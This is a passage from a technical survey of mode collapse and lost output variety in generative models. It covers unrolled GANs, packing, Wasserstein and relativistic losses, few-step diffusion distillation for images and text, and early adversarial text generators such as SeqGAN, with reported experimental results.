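3. Update the generator, discard the copy and give the real discriminator one ordinary step.

Unrolling adds a gradient term for how the discriminator would change if the generator changed, so the generator gains less from moving all its outputs to one point. Training the discriminator for k steps first would not have the same effect, because it leaves out this term. For the original loss, the term vanishes if the discriminator reaches its optimum. With ten simulated steps, the generator's outputs spread over all eight bell curves and stayed there. The computation for each update grows in proportion to k, and the method needs a gradient through the generated outputs,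 which sampled text does not provide.

### What a small discriminator cannot detect

A discriminator that is too small can miss a loss of variety even when it is trained as well as possible. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* for a discriminator with n adjustable weights. Suppose the generator produces only m outputs, drawn from the target, each equally often. If m is at least of the order of n log n/ε², then with high probability no discriminator of that size can separate the generator from the full target by more than ε.

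For any single discriminator, the average score on m random outputs from the target is close to the average over the whole target, and the chance of an error larger than ε falls exponentially as m grows. Discriminators with nearly equal weights give nearly equal scores, so the proof only has to check a finite grid of weight settings, whose size grows exponentially with the number of weights, n. At the stated m, the chance of a large error at each setting is so small that one is unlikely anywhere on the grid. Giving the discriminator more target examples does not help, because the limit depends on its number of weights.

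For a bell-curve target, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from any finite set of samples is log 2, the largest value it can take. An unlimited discriminator would therefore give this generator the worst possible score, even though a small network would score it as nearly perfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, explains that a small measured distance can mean either that the generator is close to the target or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference.

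The theorem shows that such a generator exists, but not that training finds it. It also doesn't explain why a generator would produce only a hundred out of a thousand modes. For any realistic network, n log n/ε² is far larger than a thousand, so a generator with that many distinct outputs could still cover every mode. The theorem predicts a limit on the number of distinct outputs, such as the number of different faces.

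Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for that limit with a test based on the birthday paradox. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. In general, a sample of about √N items from N equally likely ones will probably contain a duplicate. The test for images has four steps:

1. Draw s images from the generator.
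2. Use an automatic similarity measure to pick out the 20 closest pairs.
3. Have a person check whether any pair is a near-duplicate.
4. Repeat with new samples. If at least half of the batches contain a duplicate, the generator probably has no more than about s² distinct images.

On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, batches of 400 faces from a standard convolutional GAN (DCGAN) were enough to contain duplicates. That suggests the model can produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. A GAN with an added encoder needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. A model trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object needed batches of 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars, which suggests about 2,500 distinct cars. The duplicates looked quite different from the nearest training images, so the generators had not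 simply memorised examples.

One very common image can produce duplicates even when the rest of the output is varied. If a single picture has a probability of 10%, duplicates are likely in 20 samples. Arora and Zhang acknowledge this but regard such imbalance as a failure in itself. More seriously, the test lacks a comparison with likelihood training. The faces from a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator, were too blurry for people to judge duplicates. The test therefore shows that these GANs produced less variety than exists in human faces, but it doesn't show whether another method would have done better.

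Estimated variety also grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as expected from the theorem. Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test because they changed only the network's width.

### Counting modes

Missing modes are easier to count when the experimenter knows every mode in advance. In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) trained GANs on 100,000 points from a ring of eight bell curves and from a grid of 25. They drew 2,500 points from each generator and counted a mode as found if at least one point landed within three standard deviations of its centre.

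Over ten runs, the ordinary GAN found an average of 6.3 modes on the ring and 17.3 on the grid. On the ring, 98.2% of its outputs lay within three standard deviations of a mode, close to the 98.9% for the target itself. The generator had learned to stay in the ring's high-probability regions but missed about a fifth of them.

Stacked MNIST applies the same idea to images. Each picture contains three randomly chosen handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 equally likely combinations. A separate classifier identifies the digits in about 26,000 generated pictures. A perfect generator would almost never miss a combination in a sample that large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for a missing mode.

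A mode counts as found if it appears even once, so researchers also report the reverse KL divergence between the generator's mode frequencies and a uniform distribution. This is zero for perfect balance and 6.9 if every picture shows the same combination. A generator that spread its output evenly over 1,000·e^(−K) modes would have a divergence of K. A perfect generator would still measure about 0.02 because of sampling noise.

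In Metz and colleagues' experiments, a GAN whose discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size found 31 modes, and ten steps of unrolling raised this to 327. The divergence fell only from 5.99 to 4.66. An even spread over about nine modes would give the same final value, so most of the recovered modes were very rare. With a discriminator half the generator's size, unrolling raised the count from 628 to 817. Larger ordinary models found all 1,000 modes without unrolling.

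Published results for ordinary GANs on this test therefore vary widely. Lin and colleagues' DCGAN found 79 modes. It was trained with two generator updates for every discriminator update, which leaves the discriminator further behind. *When Relation Networks meet GANs* (2020) reports 923 modes for its ordinary GAN. A remedy's mode count is little evidence that the remedy works unless the same experiment includes a baseline with the same networks and training schedule.

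*(α_D, α_G)-GANs* (2023) repeated each setting with 100 random seeds and found that the coverage of ordinary and least-squares GANs worsened as the learning rate or the number of training rounds increased. A count from one checkpoint can therefore be misleading even within one experiment.

### Is the divergence to blame?

In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow argues that the choice of divergence explains neither why GANs make sharp pictures nor why they suffer mode collapse. He and many others had once believed that the pictures were sharp because GANs reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of forward KL. But GANs trained on forward KL through f-GAN still made sharp pictures and still selected few modes. GANs also often kept fewer modes than even reverse KL would favour, given their capacity. He concludes that the training procedure causes mode collapse.

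The observation about capacity agrees with the derivations. The f-GAN evidence is less conclusive because the tutorial does not say which update produced its pictures. Nowozin and colleagues recommended a non-saturating update that turns forward KL into reverse KL. If the pictures came from that update, they do not show how a GAN behaves under forward KL.

Even the correct forward-KL reward might not prevent collapse in practice, because it depends on the generator sampling the neglected mode. According to the tutorial, nearly all of this reward's gradient comes from very few samples in each batch, which makes training noisy.

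*Bidirectional Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Gradient Estimation* (2020) trains generators together with encoders, which map data back to the generator's input. On a mixture of bell curves, forward KL preserved far more modes than reverse KL, and the squared Hellinger distance fell in between, as the theory predicts. But on Stacked MNIST, the f-GAN version of forward KL found only 466 modes on average, varied enormously between runs, and sometimes collapsed. On the bell curves, the paper's own method of estimating the forward-KL gradient was more stable than f-GAN's.

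Shannon and colleagues give another reason not to rely on the name of the loss alone. Their plots of discriminator scores showed no sign of lost modes in StyleGAN, but did show collapse in a similar generator trained on handwritten digits with a mixture of reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon objectives.

Goodfellow's claim therefore holds when a generator collapses despite having enough capacity to cover every mode, but not when it drops modes because it is too restricted to cover them all.

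### Letting the discriminator see several samples

An ordinary discriminator scores each output separately, so a generator can repeat one excellent picture without any single copy looking fake. Salimans and colleagues explain that this encourages collapse because, when the outputs are already similar, the discriminator's gradients pull them all in similar directions and don't push them apart.

They proposed minibatch discrimination, which tells the discriminator how similar each output is to the others in its batch:

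1. An intermediate layer of the discriminator turns each picture into a list of features.
2. A learned transformation turns those features into several rows of numbers.
3. For each row, the layer measures the distance d to the same row for every other picture in the batch. It converts d into a closeness, e^(−d), and adds up the results.
4. The discriminator receives these sums alongside the original features and scores the picture as before.

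Training computes the sums separately for real and generated batches. A collapsed generator produces unusually large sums, which the discriminator can learn to recognise. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) replaced the learned comparison with a simpler method that measures how much each feature varies across the batch, averages the results into one number and gives it to the discriminator as an extra input.

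Lin and colleagues' packing method is even simpler. The discriminator receives m outputs at once, all real or all generated, and gives the whole set one score. Only its input layer grows, and the generator and the loss stay the same.

Packing gives the discriminator extra information and also changes which errors are easiest to detect. Suppose the target has ten equally likely modes. One generator never produces two of them and produces the other eight equally often. Another produces all ten, but five of them appear 14% of the time each and the other five 6% each. The best possible discriminator that sees one output at a time is right 60% of the time against either generator. When it sees four outputs at a time, its accuracy rises to 80% against the generator with missing modes but only 67% against the unbalanced one. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that judging several outputs together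 penalises strong mode collapse more heavily.

Their experiments compared both methods with an ordinary GAN. The table gives the average number of modes found.

| Method | Ring (8 modes) | Grid (25 modes) | Stacked MNIST (1,000 modes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 6.3 | 17.3 | 79 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 23.8 | 25 |
| Packing, 2 samples | 7.9 | 23.8 | 1,000 |
| Packing, 4 samples | 7.8 | 24.8 | 1,000 |

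Generators trained with packing produced all 1,000 digit combinations in every run, with a divergence of 0.06 to 0.07. Minibatch discrimination was unstable. Lin and colleagues suggest this may be because it increased the discriminator from 4.3 million parameters to 48 million. Packing also adds parameters to the discriminator, but these do not seem to explain its success, since changing the discriminator's width in the grid test had little effect.

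The advantage was smaller in other settings. With the small networks from the unrolling experiments and a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced 667 modes when four samples were packed together. With a discriminator half the generator's size, it produced 820, slightly fewer than the 837 with minibatch discrimination.

Lin and colleagues also repeated the birthday test on CelebA, using batches of 1,024 faces and four sizes of discriminator. The ordinary GAN produced near-duplicates in 42% to 100% of batches, compared with 0% to 33% for the packed version. The ordinary GAN's duplicates did not decline steadily as the discriminator grew, so the relationship Arora and Zhang found may depend on the set-up. Each percentage comes from only 20 batches.

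### What Wasserstein training fixes

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) used a different measure of mismatch, the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it moves. Unlike the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences, it depends on how far apart the outputs are.

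"Wasserstein GAN" uses as its main example a target spread evenly along a vertical line and a generator that produces a parallel line at distance θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is log 2 whenever θ is not zero, so it provides no gradient for moving the generator's line toward the target. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which decreases steadily as the lines get closer.

A network called a critic estimates this distance. It learns to score target outputs higher on average than generated ones, but its score may not change too steeply between nearby inputs. The original method enforced this limit by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which the paper calls "a clearly terrible way" to do it. The critic takes five training steps for each generator step.

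A better critic supplies a better gradient, so the critic can be trained to its optimum. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that mode collapse is then impossible, because it comes from a generator overreacting to a fixed discriminator. Their method worked with generator designs on which ordinary GANs failed, and its loss tracked image quality. They saw no mode collapse in any experiment, but they judged this by looking at generated images of bedrooms and reported no mode counts.

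Later counts do not support the strong claim for practical critics. Lin and colleagues' Wasserstein GAN, with networks a quarter of their usual width, produced 314 modes on Stacked MNIST. Packing two samples raised the count to 928, and packing four raised it to 966. Arora and colleagues' theorem also applies to Wasserstein training with a neural-network critic, so a critic of limited size can still fail to detect a loss of variety.

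Training can also fail to converge. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that it was unstable with high learning rates and with optimisers that use momentum. Lin and colleagues used a later version, WGAN-GP, which replaces clipping with a penalty that pushes the critic's slope towards one. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, explain that this penalty leaves the critic with a slope even when the generator has matched the target, so the critic keeps pushing the generator away from the solution.

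For text, the Wasserstein distance largely loses its main theoretical advantage over the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Arjovsky and colleagues note that on a finite set of outputs, distributions that converge under the Wasserstein distance also converge under Jensen–Shannon. A language model has no counterpart to the parallel-lines example, because it gives every text of limited length some probability, and that probability changes smoothly with the weights. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence can still be nearly flat when the model and the target barely overlap.

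### Scoring outputs in pairs

The remedy closest to current language-model training compares real and generated outputs directly. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed training the discriminator to judge whether a real example is more realistic than a generated one. The paired version works as follows:

1. Draw equal numbers of real and generated outputs and match them at random.
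2. For each pair of a real x and a generated x′, train the discriminator to reduce log(1 + exp(D(x′) − D(x))). Here D is an unrestricted score, not a probability.
3. Train the generator to reduce or reverse the difference between the two scores.

The discriminator's loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss used with language models. The generator's update differs because the language-model methods use the generated answer's score as a reward and leave out the real answer paired with it.

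With an optimal discriminator, the paired score is again the log density ratio, so any advantage of pairing must arise in training with finite samples. In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) found such an advantage in a case with two real points and two generated points that can move freely. The table shows the generator's loss after the discriminator has responded optimally.

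| Position of the generated points | Ordinary loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| One on a real point, the other elsewhere | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| One on each real point | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Under the ordinary loss, two generated points on the same real point are stuck, because moving one to the other real point first raises the loss from −0.48 to −0.35. The point can leave without any increase under the paired loss. Sun and colleagues proved that with n distinct real points, the ordinary loss has nⁿ − n! such traps, while the paired loss always has a path to the solution along which the loss never rises.

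Gradient descent may not follow the path even though it exists. The proof also does not transfer directly to language models, because it assumes outputs can change continuously, which text cannot do. Early measurements were mixed even for images. In *When Relation Networks meet GANs*, a relativistic GAN found 828 Stacked MNIST modes, while the ordinary GAN found 923.

Huang and colleagues traced part of the problem to instability. They proved that training with the paired loss alone does not always converge, and added two penalties on the slope of the discriminator's score, R₁ at real images and R₂ at generated ones. Both push the slope towards zero, so the discriminator stops moving a generator that has reached the target. Huang and colleagues proved that either penalty is enough for convergence when training starts close to the solution.

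R₁ alone did not stabilize training far from the solution. On Stacked MNIST, training diverged with both the ordinary and paired losses because the gradient on generated images exploded. Adding the second penalty made training stable, so the two losses could be compared on the same small network. The generator covered 693 modes with the ordinary loss, at a divergence of 0.93, and all 1,000 with the paired loss, at a divergence of 0.08. This is the clearest evidence that pairing itself helps, although it comes from a single dataset and network design.

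The full model, R3GAN, combines this loss with a modern network. It also found all 1,000 modes and reduced the divergence to 0.029, while StyleGAN2 found 940 modes with a divergence of 0.42. The divergence reveals differences that the mode count misses. Another method in the same comparison found every mode but had a divergence of 1.49, worse than WGAN-GP's 0.73 with 959 modes.

Photographs have no agreed list of modes, so Huang and colleagues measured recall, an estimate of the share of real images that fall within the generator's range. On 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet images, their model, R3GAN, reached a recall of 0.59. BigGAN-deep, an earlier GAN, reached 0.48, and many diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, reached about 0.63.

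## Controlled experiments on few-step diffusion models for images and text

There is no agreed list of modes for real images, but diffusion models let researchers partly work around this. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise mixed into training images. To generate an image, it starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. This typically takes 50 to 100 passes through the network, as Zhang and colleagues note, so developers often distill the original model, called the teacher, into a faster student that produces similar images in one to eight steps. Researchers can draw hundreds of samples from the teacher for a single prompt and check whether the student still covers the same range.

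### Matching the images or matching the path

Some distillation methods compare the student's finished images with a target distribution, while others make the student follow the teacher's path from noise to image.

Distribution matching distillation (DMD) compares images. It minimises reverse KL but needs no discriminator, because a diffusion model implicitly supplies ∇ₓ log p(x), the direction in which a noisy image x would become more probable. DMD trains a second diffusion model on the student's outputs to get the same quantity for q, and pushes each student image along the difference:

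∇ₓ log p(x) − ∇ₓ log q(x) = ∇ₓ log [p(x)/q(x)]

This is the slope of the log density ratio. An optimal discriminator's logit has the same slope, so DMD and a GAN trained on the logit both estimate this slope. DMD2, a later version, adds a discriminator that compares the student's images with real ones.

Adversarial diffusion distillation (ADD) also uses a discriminator and real images, but has no DMD term. The original recipe includes another loss based on the teacher, but Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* that this loss hardly contributes to the result.

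MeanFlow trains the student to follow the teacher's path from noise to image. At each point on the path, the teacher predicts a velocity, which gives the direction and size of the next small step. The student learns by regression to predict the average velocity over a long stretch, so that one of its steps covers many of the teacher's. In consistency distillation, a closely related method, the student learns to predict the same final image from different points on one path. Each starting noise has its own path, and some paths lead to unusual images, so a student that ignored those paths would make large errors on them.

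### Why one image per prompt hides lost coverage

Image benchmarks usually score one sample per prompt. Suppose a teacher generates a correct image half the time for every prompt, while its student is always correct on 70% of prompts and never on the rest. With one image per prompt, the student scores 70% and the teacher 50%. With four images per prompt, the teacher generates at least one correct image for 94% of prompts, while the student stays at 70%.

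Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, looked for this pattern using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples succeeds. The measure comes from tests of models that write code. If each sample for a prompt succeeds with probability s, then pass@k for that prompt is 1 − (1 − s)^k. To estimate it, they generate n images, where n is at least k, count the c images that pass an automatic checker, and compute

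pass@k = average over prompts of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k images contains no success. With one success among 256 images, pass@64 is 64/256, or 25%. For benchmarks with graded scores, the corresponding measure is best-of-k, the expected highest score among k images.

A model that returned the same correct image every time would score 100% on that prompt at every k, so pass@k does not measure how many different correct images a model can make. When a teacher overtakes its student, it is by sometimes succeeding on prompts where the student almost never does. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured variety directly, as the average distance between images for the same prompt in the feature space of CLIP, a network that represents images by their content.

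They first tested the measure on classifier-free guidance, a sampling setting that exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt and is known to reduce variety. With the image model SD3.5-Large, a guidance strength of 7 gave the best score for single images. A strength of 3.5 scored better after a few samples, and a strength of 1, which exaggerates nothing, also passed 7 after more. This trade-off isn't universal. With FLUX.1-dev, a strength of 3.5 beat both alternatives on the same benchmark at every number of samples.

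### Five released students

Wang and colleagues then compared five publicly released students with their teachers on four benchmarks, using 256 samples per prompt. Every student beat its teacher when each model had one attempt, but the teacher overtook the student within 256 attempts in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

The teachers often overtook their students after only a few samples. On GenAI-Bench, which tests whether images follow varied instructions, four of the teachers did so at 4 or 8 samples and ended 6 to 11 percentage points ahead when success meant reaching a fixed quality threshold. On GenEval2, which tests combinations of objects and attributes, the teacher Z-Image left 1.1% of prompts unsolved after 256 attempts, compared with 16.8% for its student, Z-Image-Turbo, even though the student scored better on single images.

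Automatic checkers make mistakes, and 256 attempts give them many chances to pass a bad image. When Wang and colleagues required two successes instead of one, the crossovers moved by at most a factor of two in k and the sizeable gaps remained. They also scored images against the wrong prompts, and only one of 3,200 passed on GenEval2 and none of 2,108 on GenAI-Bench, too few to explain the gaps.

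Correct images also became less varied. For three prompts that SD3.5-Large and its student both got right every time, SD3.5-Large's images were 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart in CLIP space as the student's.

All four exceptions came from one student, LCM-SDXL, which was trained by consistency distillation and kept its lead over its teacher on every benchmark. This suggests that path-based training preserves coverage, but the five students also differ in architecture, teacher and training data. Another student, Sana-Sprint, was trained with both consistency distillation and an adversarial loss, and its teacher overtook it.

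### One teacher, three losses

To isolate the effect of the loss, Wang and colleagues used DMD2, ADD and MeanFlow to distill FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step student design. All three runs used the same million images at 512 × 512 pixels. The researchers tested checkpoints throughout training, generating 128 samples for each GenEval2 prompt. The table gives the results at a guidance strength of 3.5, and the best-of-k comparison uses the last checkpoint.

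| Loss | Best-of-k compared with the teacher | CLIP distance within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | Ahead at small k, behind at large k | Shrinks sharply during training |
| ADD | Ahead through k = 16, behind at 32 and 64 | Fairly stable, well below the teacher's |
| MeanFlow | Ahead at every k tested | Nearly constant |

The per-prompt success rates explain the crossovers. DMD2 and ADD had high success rates on more prompts than the teacher, but they also had more prompts that they never solved. MeanFlow's success rates were closest to the teacher's, and it had the fewest unsolved prompts.

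With DMD2, coverage improved early in training and then declined. Guidance made the decline worse. At a strength of 7, the final student fell behind the teacher from k = 8 onwards and trailed by more than 11 points at k = 64. But the decline also appeared at a strength of 1, so guidance doesn't fully account for it.

ADD also lost variety, but the loss was not progressive as it was in DMD2. Its best-of-64 score peaked early and stayed below the teacher's, yet its CLIP distances did not keep shrinking. The deficit persisted but did not grow over the observed period. Wang and colleagues conclude that distribution-matching and adversarial losses both push a student towards high-density regions.

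The discriminator in ADD also compared the student's images with real images rather than the teacher's, so a student could match the real images perfectly and still produce a different range of images from the teacher. Datasets of captioned images often have only one image per caption, which gives a discriminator little direct evidence of how varied the images for one prompt should be. The experiment shows that adversarial training against real images failed to preserve this teacher's coverage, but it did not test a discriminator trained on many teacher samples for each prompt.

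A perfect copy of the teacher would only match its score, but the MeanFlow student did better. The student must therefore have changed its distribution in some way that the benchmark favours, while keeping most of its variety.

Video models showed a similar split. Two distribution-matching students scored higher than their teacher, Wan, at first but soon lost that lead as the number of samples grew. A consistency-trained student scored lower than Wan on visual quality at every sample count, though its scores for following the prompt tended to catch up.

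### Discriminators that restore variety

Other researchers use discriminators to reverse a loss of variety that they blame on reverse KL, which does not directly penalise a dropped mode.

Measurements during training support this account. *DistillAlign* (Li, Zou et al., 2026) trained a video student with DMD and no discriminator. The student's visual score rose from 82.6 to 84.7 over the first 1,000 steps and then fell to 83.9 by step 2,500, while its diversity fell at every checkpoint. Coverage, the share of teacher videos with a student video nearby in feature space, dropped from 0.65 to 0.53 over the DMD stage. Adding a small consistency loss counteracted the drift.

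DMD2's discriminator was one response to this problem. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) describes it as only a partial remedy, because adversarial training is unstable and the real data influence the student only indirectly. Lu and colleagues also regard it as a counterweight that leaves the mode-seeking loss in place. They replace the DMD loss altogether with a method they call adversarial distribution matching:

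1. Generate an image with the student and add noise to it.
2. Let the teacher remove a little of the noise. From the same noisy image, let a second diffusion model, trained on the student's outputs, do the same.
3. Train a discriminator to distinguish the two slightly cleaner images, and train the student so that they become harder to tell apart.

Here the discriminator compares the student with the teacher, and training needs no real images. The added noise helps with missing modes because very different images look alike under heavy noise, so the teacher's prediction can point towards an image that the student never produces.

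Lu and colleagues train with a hinge loss, which reduces the total variation distance, ½ Σ|p(x) − q(x)|, when the discriminator is ideal. In the earlier three-answer example, this distance is 0.36 for the narrow generator and 0.31 for the spread one, so it favours the spread generator, which has better coverage, whereas reverse KL favours the narrow one. But the student still receives its gradient only through images it generates, so a better divergence does not remove the sampling problem.

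For one-step students, they begin with a separate round of adversarial training on images made by the teacher. They argue that reverse KL works poorly when the student and teacher distributions barely overlap, and that this first round increases the overlap before the later loss is applied. To measure variety, they generated four images per prompt and averaged the perceptual distance between them. Their student scored 0.716, compared with 0.694 for its teacher SDXL, 0.672 for DMD2 and 0.607 for ADD.

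A student that matched the teacher exactly would have scored 0.694. The excess could be extra variety, but it could also come from visual errors, since perceptual distance counts any visible difference. LCM, the consistency method whose SDXL student kept its lead in the pass@k comparison, scored only 0.626 on this test. Lu and colleagues ran LCM in a single step in their quality comparison and found far worse image quality than for the other students, so blurred images may explain part of the low score. Whatever the cause, a method can do well on one of the two measures and poorly on the other.

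The source of the gain over DMD2 is also uncertain. When Lu and colleagues replaced the DMD loss with their own and kept the initial training fixed, one measure of human preference rose from 21.9 to 22.3. They reported no diversity figures for that swap, so some of the extra diversity may come from the initial training.

*BiWM* (Rui, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness in interactive video without a discriminator. To encourage mode coverage, it adds losses that train the student to reconstruct real videos and reproduce the teacher's denoising paths. The paper's example video was hazy and barely moved with DMD alone, but was sharper and moved more with the added losses. This comparison is visual, uses one prompt and one random seed, and does not measure coverage.

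The findings that adversarial students lose variety and that discriminators restore it are compatible, because they use different baselines. Wang and colleagues compare students with the full teacher and with path regression. Lu and colleagues compare their method with other fast students, including those trained on reverse KL. A discriminator can preserve more variety than reverse KL but less than the teacher had. The targets also differ, since ADD's discriminator learns from real images and Lu and colleagues' discriminator learns from the teacher's predictions.

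The FLUX study has no run with reverse KL alone, so it can't show whether DMD2's discriminator slowed the contraction or contributed to it. ADD's stable deficit and the steady decline in *DistillAlign* make reverse KL the more likely cause of the progressive part of the contraction. A direct test would train the same student with DMD alone, with DMD plus a discriminator, and with a discriminator that sees only teacher samples.

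Lost variety may also be recoverable after training. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) separates a student's first denoising step from the remaining steps and corrects only the first. If this correction is enough to restore variety, the later steps can still produce the missing images, and the student loses variety mainly because its first step maps different starting noises to similar results.

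### A discriminator for partly masked text

Diffusion also works for text, with masking in place of noise. A masked diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blank positions and fills in some of them at each step, using all the words already visible. It learns by predicting hidden words in real texts. Filling many positions at once makes it fast, but the model draws those words independently of each other.

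Suppose the target is "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A model that fills both positions in one step chooses the words independently, so it can give each word its correct frequency, but it will then write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Minimizing forward KL leads to this solution. Reverse KL is infinite for this solution, because the target never contains the mixed names, and is lowest for a model that always writes the same city. The choice of divergence therefore matters for a very fast text student, which must fill several positions independently in each step. With two steps, the model in this example can fill one position and then choose a word that fits for the other.

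Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct*, train such a student with a discriminator. Their method, DiDi-Instruct, repeats four steps:

1. Let the student and the teacher each write a text from a fully masked sequence.
2. Mask both texts again, hiding each word with the same probability.
3. Train the discriminator to tell the two partly masked texts apart. Average its logits over the masked positions to estimate the log density ratio between student and teacher.
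4. Normalise this estimate across the batch, as GRPO does, and use it as the reward in a policy-gradient update.

The method follows reverse KL, averaged over different amounts of masking. Masking makes the two distributions overlap, which keeps their ratio finite and makes the discriminator's task harder. Zheng and colleagues also start the discriminator from the teacher's weights, train it alone before training the student, and clip large rewards. They report that the discriminator's accuracy never saturated.

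The teacher had 169 million parameters and took 1,024 steps to generate 1,024 tokens. Its texts had a perplexity of 38.5 and an entropy of 5.22. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to another model, GPT-2 Large. Entropy measures the variety of tokens within a text. After training, the discriminator can also guide the student's sampling, and the table gives results with and without this guidance.

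| Steps | Perplexity, guided | Entropy, guided | Perplexity, unguided | Entropy, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.2 | 5.17 | 88.3 | 5.11 |
| 16 | 38.2 | 5.21 | 44.0 | 5.16 |
| 32 | 25.0 | 5.18 | 28.4 | 5.12 |
| 64 | 21.9 | 5.15 | 21.9 | 5.06 |
| 128 | 18.4 | 5.15 | 18.3 | 5.00 |

The student reached the teacher's perplexity in 16 steps with guidance, a 64-fold reduction, and in between 16 and 32 steps without it. Distillation took about one hour on a single H100 processor, compared with more than 20 hours for earlier methods that train in several rounds. At matched perplexity, the student generated 2,366 tokens per second, 13.2 times as fast as a model of the same size that generates one token at a time.

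The student's perplexity of 18, compared with 38.5 for the teacher's own texts, means that its writing is much more predictable than the teacher's, not that it matches the teacher more closely. The student may have avoided some of the teacher's mistakes, but it may also have concentrated on the teacher's more probable outputs, as reverse KL would encourage. Entropy within each text fell by only about 1% with guidance and 4% without it at 128 steps. This rules out severe repetition within texts but not between them, since a model that wrote the same varied paragraph every time would also have normal entropy.

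DiDi-Instruct's text samples overlapped with one another less than those of two other distilled models, SDTT and DUO, which gives some reassurance about their variety. On protein sequences, where an established tool can group similar samples, the student's samples were about as varied as its teacher's, particularly with few steps.

The ablations show that the training is delicate. Zheng and colleagues split each update so that the student also trains on partly masked texts, because they expected a student trained only from fully masked sequences to collapse into repetitive text. When they removed the split from the full method, perplexity at 8 steps rose above 33,000 and entropy rose to 6.77, so the output was close to random words. In this test, the main problem was instability rather than the mode collapse they had expected.

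A larger version with 424 million parameters gave similar results, reaching a perplexity of 32.8 in 16 steps, 11% lower than its teacher's in 1,024 steps. Zheng and colleagues have not yet scaled the method to billions of parameters, where it becomes difficult to hold the teacher, student and discriminator in memory together.

### A second diffusion model instead

Li, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Diffusion Language Models via Inverse Distillation*, replace the discriminator with a second diffusion model, as DMD does for images. They train it to restore masked words in the student's own texts. The student's loss is then

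(teacher's restoration error on the student's texts) − (second model's error on the same texts)

If the student's texts exactly follow the teacher's target distribution, a second model trained on those texts can do no better than the teacher, and the difference between them, which serves as the loss, is zero. Otherwise the second model does better, and training adjusts the student to reduce that advantage. With an optimal second model, the loss is provably never smaller than KL(q‖p) and reaches zero only when the distributions match. The method therefore limits reverse KL without estimating a density ratio.

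It also avoids policy gradients. During training, the student passes on the probability of every word at each position instead of a single sampled word, so the gradient can flow back from the loss. The student therefore gets feedback on every position, whereas DiDi-Instruct gives each text a single reward.

With a masked diffusion teacher, the student needed 16 steps instead of 1,024. Its perplexity was 32.7, compared with the teacher's 41.3, and its entropy was 5.4, slightly above the teacher's 5.3. For an older type of text diffusion model, the number of steps fell only fourfold. For a third type, which replaces words with random ones instead of masking them, the best combination of student and sampling rule reduced the number of steps from 1,024 to 4.

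The masked student's text became less varied as it took more steps, with entropy falling from 5.4 at 16 steps to 4.7 at 128 and 4.2 at 1,024. SDTT, a consistency-based student for the same type of teacher, stayed at about 5.4 from 128 steps upwards, although it needed 128 steps to reach the teacher's perplexity. The contrast resembles the one between DMD2 and MeanFlow in images, but it concerns variety within texts, not the range of texts a model can write. DiDi-Instruct also uses reverse KL but kept its entropy at 5.15 at 128 steps, so the loss of variety is not inevitable. This comparison is loose, however, because DiDi-Instruct had a different teacher and sampling method.

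Path-based training is harder for text because words jump from masked to visible, with no smooth path between the two states. *Latent Shadows* (2026) constructs one by treating masked diffusion as the visible result of a hidden continuous process. Consistency distillation along that path made generation 16 times as fast and lowered perplexity below the teacher's.

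## Small text generators compared with ordinary likelihood training

From 2016 to about 2021, researchers trained small text generators against discriminators to write captions, news sentences and short reviews. The first papers reported that this produced better text than maximum likelihood training. In more careful comparisons from 2018 onwards, likelihood-trained models usually matched or beat the adversarially trained ones when variety was counted along with quality.

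Adversarial training was appealing because it removes a mismatch called exposure bias. Maximum likelihood trains a model to predict each word from the real text before it, but when the model generates text, it continues its own output. An early mistake can produce wording that never occurred in training, where further mistakes are likely. A generator trained against a discriminator learns from its own sentences instead.

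### SeqGAN

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, set out the recipe that many later papers adapted. Their generator is an LSTM, a recurrent network that handles one token at a time and carries a summary of the text so far. Training has five steps:

1. Train the generator on real sentences with maximum likelihood.
2. Let it write sentences, and train a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The discriminator scores only complete sentences.
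3. Let the generator write a new sentence. For each word, keep the text up to that word, let the generator complete it several times, and average the discriminator's scores for the completions. This average is the word's reward.
4. Update the generator by policy gradient, using these rewards.
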